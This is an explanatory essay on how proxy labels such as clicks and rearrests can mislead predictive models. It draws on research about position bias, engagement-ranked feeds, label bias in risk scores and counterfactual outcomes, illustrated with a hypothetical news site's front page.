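An error that depends on the target can limit the gains from selection even if it averages zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which the target is a standard normal variable and the proxy is exact except for cases within one standard deviation of the mean, which get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. At high enough cutoffs, nearly all the selected cases come from this middle group and have large positive errors. None of them has a target above 1, so the average target levels off at about 1 however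 strict the selection becomes. The size of the pool also matters, because a search over enough candidates can amplify a dependence between score and error that is vanishingly small for each candidate, as *The random analyst* (2026) proves.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape what a user wants. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than as evidence about real platforms, which seems right given how simple it is. It does show that the top-ranked algorithm can do poorly on the goal even when the measure correlates well with the goal across all candidates.

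### When an extra feature does harm

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the grounds that a useless one will simply get little weight. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can backfire when the label is a proxy. They compare a model that predicts the proxy from features X with one that also uses a feature Z, and measure both by their squared error on the target:

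error with Z − error without Z = V − 2K

V is the extra variance in the proxy that Z explains, and it can't be negative. K is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the target among cases with the same X. Adding Z helps only if K is more than half of V. If the model is linear in Z, it is better to leave Z out when, among cases with the same X, Z rises with the proxy and falls with the target, or the reverse.

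In the front-page example, suppose newsworthiness equals importance, I. Curiosity accounts for 0.36 of the total variance of 0.45 in click propensity but has no covariance with newsworthiness, so including it raises the squared error in predicting newsworthiness from 0.49 to 0.85. A model without curiosity predicts 0.3I, which explains only the remaining 0.09, or 20 percent of the variance in click propensity, compared with 100 percent for the model that includes it. However, the model without curiosity ranks stories perfectly by newsworthiness, because 0.3I puts them in the same order as I. A developer who compared the two models on held-out clicks would choose the one that includes curiosity, even though it is worse at predicting newsworthiness.

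Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is the risk scores that help American judges decide whom to detain. The target is future crime and the proxy is rearrest. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to accumulate the same number of arrests, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and may be less likely to commit another. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict rearrest would then raise its estimate of that person's future crime when it should lower it.

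The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Since nobody records all crime, they simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it related to the district. The model without the district did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and the fuller model did better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from the data which assumption is true, so the choice of features depends on a judgement about policing and crime.

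Their health example includes a recorded measure of the target. Both models predicted patients' future medical costs, to choose whom to enrol in a programme for people with complex needs. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used 128 because the researchers left out past costs and demographic details but kept current health. They counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The data were synthetic, built to preserve the statistical relationships in real records, so the exact numbers matter less than the consistent direction of the results.

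Using fewer features is not always better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more features generally help predict both proxy and target if the two differ only by independent random noise. If newsworthiness were I + C, a ranking that used both qualities would have a correlation of 0.95 with it, compared with 0.71 for importance alone. Features can also be hard to remove. If the news site deleted a column for curiosity, the model would recover much of it from the headline, as Isley and colleagues' models recovered gender from essays. Those researchers propose restricting the model to features that experts have defined in a rubric.

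### When a proxy is harmless

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out what happens to the weights in a linear regression. Let β be the weights that the regression would give the features if it could train on the target. Let the error be the proxy minus the target, and suppose that a regression of this error on the features and the target gives weights α for the features and γ for the target. Training on the proxy then gives

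(1 + γ)β + α

The part of the error that is proportional to the target multiplies every weight by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged as long as 1 + γ is positive. The part that depends on the features changes the weights relative to one another. In the front-page example, training on newsworthiness would give weights of 1 for importance and 0 for curiosity. The error adds −0.7 and 0.6 to these, which produces the click model's weights of 0.3 and 0.6. Mikhaeil and colleagues also give a minimum for the resulting increase in squared error. With independent, standardised features, this minimum is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, here 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85.

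Diabetes illustrates the problem when a diagnosis is the proxy for having the disease. By one estimate, 29 percent of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. If a tenth of each group had diabetes, a model that perfectly predicted each group's rate of diagnosis would put the risk at 7.1 percent for the uninsured and 8.4 percent for the insured. A clinic that used it to decide whom to test would favour the people who already get tested more. In survey data that included blood tests, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and that adding insurance status as a feature made the predictions worse.

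How closely a proxy must match the target depends on how the site uses the predictions. If the site needs the actual level of newsworthiness, the proxy's error must average zero for every combination of features. If it only needs to rank stories, the error does no harm as long as a higher expected proxy always means a higher expected target. For example, the ranking would still be correct if clicks overstated every story's newsworthiness by the same amount, or tenfold.

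Yes-or-no decisions can tolerate errors that would spoil a ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider labels that flip with a probability f that varies from case to case but is always below one half and is the same for true yeses and true noes. If η is the true probability of a yes, the faulty labels have a probability of

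f + (1 − 2f)η

The probability the model learns is above one half exactly when η is, so using one half as the cutoff still gives the best classification. But the order of the stories can change. Suppose one story has a 90 percent chance of being newsworthy and a label that flips 40 percent of the time, while another has a 70 percent chance and a label that flips 5 percent of the time. The model learns 58 percent for the first and 68 percent for the second. It correctly classifies both as newsworthy but ranks them in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues show that the order is preserved if, roughly, flips are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer.

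The news site can't check any of these conditions with its archive of clicks, because each depends on how the label relates to a target that the archive doesn't contain. Li and colleagues also argue that label bias in general can't be detected from data alone, because whether it exists depends on what the model is for. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this kind of bias as harder to detect than others. To find it, the site would need at least a sample of stories with independent judgements of their newsworthiness.

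## What a click measures, and what ranking by engagement does

On the made-up front page, clicks depended only on a story's importance, the curiosity its headline aroused, and chance. Real readers click for many other reasons, and they often skip stories that interest them.

### Why readers click, and why they don't

In *What clicks actually mean*, Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer (2018) had 56 news users in the Netherlands think aloud while they browsed. They identified 30 cognitive, emotional and practical considerations behind clicking or not clicking.

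People clicked on stories that touched their own lives, happened nearby or gave them something to talk about, all reasons an editor would approve of. Other reasons have little to do with a story's merit. *Why we click on news stories*, the American Press Institute's summary of the study, mentions prominent placement, eye-catching pictures and names that sounded familiar but that the reader couldn't place. People also clicked because a story irritated them, as with an article about an anti-gay law in Uganda. Hardly anyone mentioned how recent a story was.

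Informative headlines could reduce a story's clicks, because participants passed over stories whose headlines already told them most of what they wanted to know, even on topics of great interest to them. Suppose the news site's headlines are "Council rejects its own budget, 14 votes to 9" and "Why she finally walked out", the second about a footballer's divorce. A reader who cares about the council learns the result from the headline and moves on without clicking, so the log doesn't record their interest. A reader who is curious about the divorce has to click to learn anything. Clickbait headlines deliberately raise a question and withhold the answer, and a model trained on clicks learns to favour them.

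Participants also skipped long stories when checking the news on the way to work, and skipped videos that might use up their data. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer conclude that a lack of clicks doesn't measure a lack of interest. This is a serious problem for a training set, because most of its labels are non-clicks. If 9 percent of visitors click on a story, the other 91 percent are labeled "no", and those labels don't distinguish a bored reader from one who was in a hurry or already knew the news. Thinking aloud can also miss some reasons, because people can report only the ones they notice, and they may not notice their habits.

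For a 2019 report, the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, gave 24 people from the Oxford area 36 cards, each with the headline of a real story, and interviewed them as they arranged the cards from the story they were most likely to read to the least. Relevance to their own family, work or community explained most of their choices. They freely admitted to reading amusing or weird stories, but most clearly distinguished trivial stories from important ones. One participant interested in technology gave priority to a story about pollution because they were more worried about the planet and "what's left for my children".

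The report also gives a reason serious news draws fewer clicks than people's interest in it suggests. Big public affairs stories run for days on television, on radio and in every paper, so many people know the news before they see the headline. A celebrity story often runs once, in a single outlet, so readers who want it have to click. Celebrity stories could therefore get more clicks even among people who cared equally about both.

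In a 2017 survey that the report cites, 47 percent of British respondents were very or extremely interested in political news and 18 percent in entertainment and celebrity news. Lists of most-read stories look quite different. Perhaps people exaggerate their interest in politics when a pollster asks, or perhaps they get their political news elsewhere. The card sorting can't show which explanation is right, because participants ranked headlines in front of an interviewer and nobody tracked what they read afterwards. The Reuters Institute nevertheless advises journalists who value civic news to trust their instincts over "Most Read" lists. Twenty-four interviews are weak support for that advice, but they show that a reader can click on one story and think another more important.

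### Where the story was on the page

People are more likely to click on items near the top of a page, even when something lower down would suit them better. This is position bias. A common simplification splits the chance of a click in two:

P(click) = P(notice the story in that position) × P(click, having noticed it)

Suppose 100,000 people visit the front page in a day. All of them notice the divorce story at the top, but only 30 percent notice the council budget story halfway down. If 9 percent of the people who notice the divorce story click on it, it gets 9,000 clicks. If 10 percent of the people who notice the budget story click on it, it gets 3,000. The divorce story gets three times as many clicks, even though people who notice the budget story are slightly more likely to click on it.

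The site could correct for position if it knew what share of visitors noticed each story, but its archive records where stories appeared, not where people looked. Researchers have used eye-tracking to measure what people notice in search results, and search engines now allow for the extra clicks that a high rank brings. On a news page, the effect of position is harder to estimate from old data because editors tend to put stories near the top when they expect people to want them, so a high click count could reflect the position, the story or both.

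*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor et al., 2026) estimates that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that they watch it.

If the ranking also depends on past clicks, an early advantage can grow. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of its popularity. A news site that reranks its stories every few minutes by recent clicks could likewise make a story dominate because it happened to get many clicks in its first half hour.

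Many platforms log what they recommend to each user, but these logs can miss much of what people see. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared recommendations with clicks using six months of data from a mobile news app. For 11,440 clicks, the app had also logged a list of recommendations for the same user on the same day. Only 11.3 percent of the clicked articles were on that list, compared with 9.1 percent expected by chance from the articles the app recommended to anyone that day. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, and modules of headlines alone accounted for 65 percent.

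The log also doesn't show whether a recommended article ever appeared on the user's screen, or whether the list came before the click. If developers trained a model on these lists, with clicked articles as positive examples and the rest as negative, many of the negatives would be articles the user never saw. The model would also miss almost nine-tenths of what people opened. The clicks record only that someone opened an article, since the app didn't measure reading time.

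### The inversion problem

Even perfect records of what everyone saw would not show why they clicked. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use that name for any task where the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data contain only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the crew can convert those times into distances only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Inferring preferences from clicks similarly requires an account of how preferences produce clicks. That need is easier to overlook because clicks seem to have an obvious meaning.

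Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. It keeps milk in stock, and it sometimes orders a new food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos and has kept the habit in check by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders more bags, then bigger ones, and the owner eats far more of them than they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the manufacturer's only aim is a pantry that people enjoy in the long run, so greed can't explain the failure. The pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but it fails because it uses this as its measure of what the owner wants to eat.

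Suppose 9 percent of visitors click on the divorce story. All of them may have wanted to read it, or 3 percent may have wanted to while the other 6 percent clicked on impulse and wished they hadn't. More data would make the estimate of 9 percent more precise, but it wouldn't show how many of those visitors wanted to read the story.

A second kind of behaviour can help if the site also has a model of its readers. Suppose 40 percent of the people who click read to the end. If willing readers finish 80 percent of the time and impulsive ones 20 percent, then the share x who were willing satisfies

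0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.4

This gives x = 1/3, so 3 percent of all visitors wanted the story. But if impulsive readers finish 35 percent of the time, x falls to 1/9, and only 1 percent of visitors wanted it. The logs are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the assumed finishing rates, which have to come from psychology or from asking some readers.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using both behavioural data and surveys. Platforms already record behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, from a quick click to reading an article all the way through. Clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want from the kinds of content where these behaviours diverge most. A platform could give more weight to the slower behaviours, but even those are partly automatic. To estimate what people would choose if they were fully deliberate, it would have to extrapolate beyond its data,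 which requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour. Surveying a small sample of users could help to show how behaviour relates to preference, and the platform could then apply the result to everyone. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, formal methods that combine psychology and machine learning in this way don't yet exist. They cite position bias as a case where a partial solution was useful, because correcting for it improved search rankings even though no one fully understood what searchers wanted.

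They also cite an audit of Facebook in which two of them took part. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers controlled for how interested users were in the content. When asked, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. So the feed had probably learned from people's quick reactions a bias they wouldn't have endorsed on reflection.

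Habit distorts the record in a similar way. People try new things less often than would be good for them, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. If a reader always opens the football page first, the model will keep offering football and get little chance to learn that the reader would also have enjoyed a long report on the council.

Training on editors' choices instead of readers' clicks doesn't avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet they know of no system for automating medical judgments that accounts for fatigue. Similarly, an editor may pick a lead story at midnight that they wouldn't defend the next morning, but the archive records that choice the same way as any other.

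### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the gap on a real feed. It studied Twitter in February 2023, around the time when the algorithm ranked tweets by the predicted chances of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

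The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged the tweet's leaning and any hostility towards the other side.

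People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts may want an angry feed. Comparing the algorithm's tweets with the chronological list of recent tweets from followed accounts allows for that choice. But people might also prefer the angrier tweets among those available to them, so the researchers needed the last question as well.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

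| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

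Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological list. For hostility towards an out-group, the figures were 46 and 38 percent. These differences are moderate, and many angry tweets would have reached people without the algorithm.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm led people to spend more time on the platform, which suggested that they preferred it. When asked, users preferred its selection only very slightly, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. The signal the algorithm learned from seems to have been a weak guide to what people wanted overall and a misleading one for politics.

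One of the researchers' five hypotheses failed. They had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from what participants said they wanted. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make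 a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. The algorithm had shown people more political tweets from the other side than the chronological list had, 16 percent against 11.

The list had to come from only twenty tweets, about half of which the algorithm had chosen for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. But it relied on a judgment about hostility that wasn't in the users' answers.

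Oddly, asking people reduced the bias towards their own group on Facebook but seemed to increase it on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, unlike the quick reactions behind racial or religious bias. Part of the contrast could also come from what people are willing to admit. Many people would be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they prefer posts by friends of their own race, while few would mind saying that they prefer posts by their own party.

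The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one after another isn't much like scrolling. Because the audit captures a single moment, it also can't show whether the effects on readers last, or how much of the anger in the chronological list came from people learning to write what the algorithm promotes.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (Twitter until that July) to a chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, as reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted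 those of traditional news organisations. Switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. These results are from 2023 and shouldn't be taken to describe X's feed today.

### Experiments with other feeds

Outside researchers can't change X's algorithm, so they can't easily tell which part of it causes an effect. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, led by William Brady and published in Nature in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election, 2,000 users each got one of three feeds, assigned at random. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The team designed the third, which it calls "diversified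 extremity", to limit the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking very frequent posters lower.

The engagement feed showed people roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and as much as 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school, reports a 57 percent increase after the election for political posts alone. People with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. They were also worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts disagree about whether they overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance.

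Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts, and the engagement feed didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The posts apparently rose because a small group responded to them heavily. A label that adds up everyone's engagement gives such a group a lot of influence. If five people in a hundred reply to a post ten times each and the rest ignore it, it collects 50 responses, more than a post that 40 people like once. Engagement rankings may have this effect more generally. In an experiment with lists of news stories, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that giving more weight to engagement and personalisation increased the popularity of stories consumed by people with extreme views.

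After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. They also saw less toxic content, but it isn't clear how surprising that is. Kellogg Insight describes the feed as giving less weight to the loudest accounts without judging content, while Northwestern University describes it as also lowering the probability of toxic posts. If the feed screened for toxicity directly, the result mostly confirms that the screen worked. Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks is a short time to find changes in behaviour.

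Changes to a feed have had much smaller effects on people's attitudes than on what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other. Studies with Meta that switched users to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources found none either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of three platforms over six months, and affective polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations on average. The evidence that using engagement as a label selects posts people don't want is therefore stronger and more consistent than the evidence that it changes their politics.

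An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports a more direct comparison of engagement and value. In a 2022 experiment, 742 people installed a browser extension that, for some of them, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People with the filter spent about 9 percent less time on Facebook each day. Their own posts also became less toxic, so in this case the feed did affect behaviour.

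To test whether those people lost something they valued, a separate experiment asked 4,120 participants how much money they would want for reading more posts of the same kind. Toxic posts made people 18 percent more likely to open the comments. But judging by the money they asked for, some of these posts made people worse off, and the overall effect on welfare was mixed. More clicks therefore didn't reliably indicate a better or worse experience.

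### The case for engagement

Engagement still has some value as a signal despite these findings, and Milli and colleagues don't recommend dropping it. For most items a platform has to rank, the realistic alternative is no information about a person's tastes.

In the Netflix study, Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model to the viewing of two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. They then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its personalized recommendations with simpler ones.

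| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of personalised system Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The popular titles and the older system would also have made people's viewing less varied. The researchers checked the model by comparing its predictions of how viewers switch between titles with the results of a randomised experiment, and found a correlation of 0.86.

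Their results also show that position bias alone explains little of why people watch what Netflix recommends. They compared the chance that a person watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51 percent of the difference arose because the person was already more likely to watch the title. Another 42 percent arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the people Netflix chose for them than on others. The effect of recommending a title to an average user made up only 7 percent, even though that alone triples the chance of viewing.

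This evidence is limited because it uses engagement to measure the value of a system trained on engagement. The smart pantry would pass the same test, because its owner would eat less if it ordered at random. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with whether subscribers stay, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Five of the six worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Still, people choose a film more slowly than they tap on a headline, and they probably regret the choice less often, so engagement may be a considerably better label for Netflix than for a news site.

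Quick reactions aren't always mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that automatic behaviour is usually helpful, and that it can be better than deliberation in familiar, predictable situations. A regular reader who opens the football results without thinking may be making the right choice. They also concede that nobody can hope to measure a person's true preferences. Critics of ranking by engagement therefore can't claim that platforms are ignoring a perfect label.

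Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. The questions can also be too broad. As the Reuters Institute points out, "international" news could cover an American election or the troubles of French start-ups, so two people who tick the same box may have different stories in mind.

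In Park's data, users' stated interests matched their clicks somewhat better than chance. Users of the news app had chosen the categories that interested them, and for 77 percent of the 698 users in this comparison, those choices included the category they clicked on most. When Park shuffled the choices among users at random, the figure was still 62 percent, because many people like the same popular categories. Stated interests captured the range of what someone read less well. On average, the overlap between a user's chosen categories and their three most-clicked ones was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

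The news site would run into the same limits if it asked readers to choose topics. Someone who ticks "local politics" probably cares more than most about the council's budget, but may already have heard about the vote on the radio. The site also can't tell from the ticked box whether the budget should lead the page instead of a school closure, because that requires a judgment about those two stories.

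## Why a good prediction can be a bad choice

An accurate click model can pick the wrong lead story even for a publisher who wants only clicks, because archived clicks depend partly on where editors placed each story. Correcting for position doesn't fully solve the problem, since the right choice depends on how many clicks each possible arrangement of the stories would get.

Suppose the page has a lead slot and a lower slot, and the two stories to place are a football match report and a story about a school closure. Fans look for the match report wherever it is, so 10 percent of visitors click on it in the lead slot and 9 percent in the lower one. Few people go looking for school news, so 6 percent click on the closure story in the lead slot and 2 percent in the lower one.

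| Lead story | Clicks on match report | Clicks on school closure | Total per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| School closure | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The match report gets more clicks than the school closure in either position, so a ranking by predicted clicks puts it first, even after a correction for position bias. But the better choice depends on how much each story gains from the lead slot. Per 100 visitors, the match report gains 1 click and the school closure gains 4, so the site gets 3 more clicks in total if it leads with the school closure.

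If every visitor sees the same page, the site observes only one of the two outcomes for each story. The other, what would have happened if the editor had chosen differently, is called the counterfactual outcome. The site can estimate it from stories that ran in other positions, but only if those stories were otherwise similar.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test for finding such problems. Designers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what could still go wrong. Here, a model that perfectly predicted each story's clicks in the lead slot would still pick the match report.

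### Five ways a label can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues show where labels come from with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision depends on features the model can use and on context that only people know. The decision may affect both the target and the proxy label. On a front page, the features include the headline and topic, the context might be a phone call from a reporter, and the decision is where to put the story.

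The decision's effect on the label matters most. Moving a story up the page, for example, changes how many people click on it. Laboratory studies of how people use predictions often involve tasks where the decision can't affect the outcome, such as guessing the nutrients in a meal, but organisations usually deploy predictions to help change what happens. Of the five sources of bias that Guerdan and colleagues identify, only outcome measurement error can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome.

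Outcome measurement error is the systematic gap between label and target that makes a click model overrate celebrity stories.

Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. A school might want to know which students would fail without tutoring, but its records include weak students who passed because they had a tutor. A model trained on those records will underestimate the risk for similar students, especially those whom tutoring helps most. An organisation handing out help needs to predict what happens without it, while a bank deciding on a loan needs to predict what happens if it lends. The news site needs to predict how a story would do both with and without the lead slot, because the difference is the value the slot adds.

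Some outcomes never enter the data, a problem called selective labels. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants offend on bail only if it releases them. Similarly, the site has no clicks for stories it rejected and no lead-slot clicks for stories it ran halfway down the page. These gaps affect testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. If the new model would lead with a council story that editors put halfway down the page, the archive can't show whether that would have worked.

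Selection bias makes these gaps uneven. If editors have led with football 2,000 times and with council business 30 times, the model will predict much more accurately how football does in the lead slot. In criminal justice, models that predict rearrest are less accurate for groups that courts have historically denied bail, because fewer people from those groups appear in the data.

Confounding occurs when something unrecorded influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, editors might lead with a council story only when a reporter has told them a scandal is about to break. Those stories might draw 8 percent of visitors, while an ordinary council story would draw 4 percent in the same slot. The archive doesn't record the reporter's tip, so the model would predict 8 percent for an ordinary story too. The same problem arises when doctors give a drug to patients who look sicker than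 their charts suggest, which makes the drug seem less effective than it is.

Standard methods of causal inference can adjust for recorded differences between stories, but they can't fully correct for unrecorded ones. Guerdan and colleagues note that when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, a person can use information the model lacks to improve on its prediction.

### Correct labels for the wrong question

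A label can be correct and still be the wrong basis for a decision. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a well-known case from the 1990s. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

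According to doctors, asthmatics with pneumonia probably looked safe because they received more aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatics low priority and taken that care away.

The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under the care patients actually got. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. A hospital that uses medical spending as a label for illness can switch to a better measure of health. Here, though, there was no sign that anyone had miscounted the deaths, and a more careful record wouldn't show what would have happened to the asthmatics under ordinary care. Data on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't show this either, because its doctors would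 go on treating asthmatics differently. Collecting the missing label directly would mean withholding treatment from people who need it.

The network was trained to predict actual deaths, but Tal argues that judging it by that task confuses the labels with the variable that decision makers care about. The AUC of 0.86 was a fair measure of how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, but it overstated how useful the network would be for deciding who needed that care. Correcting the model to give asthmatics priority would have made it both fairer and more accurate about what the doctors wanted to know.

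Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve. Physicists therefore vary the density of atoms in their clocks and use theory to estimate what the frequency would be at zero density. They include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical models to do something similar by reporting accuracy relative to the counterfactual quantity, with a margin for what they don't know.

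They would have to state what they are holding equal, and that takes medical knowledge. For example, it makes little sense to allocate resources to children with asthma by the diagnosis they would have had as adults. Causal inference can help, and so can readable models, which Caruana's team used to find the problem. A news site has an easier task than a hospital because it can show two page layouts to different visitors without endangering anyone.

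### What a score for each story leaves out

Even a correct estimate of how many clicks each story would gain from the lead slot leaves out the publisher's other aims, which might include keeping subscribers, avoiding libel suits and making sure that voters know about the council's budget. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment considers pain and the patient's wishes as well as the chance of survival. Researchers call it omitted-payoffs bias when a model's label reflects only part of what the decision maker values. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the term covers both prediction errors and aims beyond the predicted risk.

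Designers can add terms to the score for some of these aims, as platforms do when they combine predicted clicks, comments and shares. This works for qualities of a single story, such as its legal risk, but not for qualities of the page as a whole.

Suppose 40 of every 100 visitors would be glad to read the match report, and 38 of those 40 would also be glad to read about a player's transfer. Another 25, none of whom follow football, would be glad to read about the school closure. If the page has room for two stories, ranking stories by how many visitors want each one selects both football stories, and 40 visitors find something they want. A page with the match report and the school closure would satisfy 65.

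By this measure, the transfer story would satisfy 38 people on its own but adds nothing once the match report is on the page. Its contribution depends on what else is on the page, so no fixed score can represent it. The site would have to score whole pages, or choose stories one at a time and update the scores after each choice. It would also have to decide how much a second football story is worth to a fan, which clicks on individual stories don't show.

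### When some mistakes cost more than others

Predictions also become decisions through a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that failing to detect pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. If the probability of pneumonia is p, treating it as present is the better choice when

99p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1 percent. A model can therefore be right that a patient probably doesn't have pneumonia, and the doctor can be right to act as if the patient does. On a front page, if burying a real flood warning is 99 times as bad as leading with a false alarm, the site should lead with any warning that has more than a 1 percent chance of being real.

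Developers can take these costs into account at two points. They can multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training, so that the model learns to give inflated probabilities. Or they can train the model in the ordinary way and adjust its probability q afterwards:

adjusted prediction = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

An estimate of 1 percent becomes 50 percent, so an ordinary cutoff of one half then gives the right decision.

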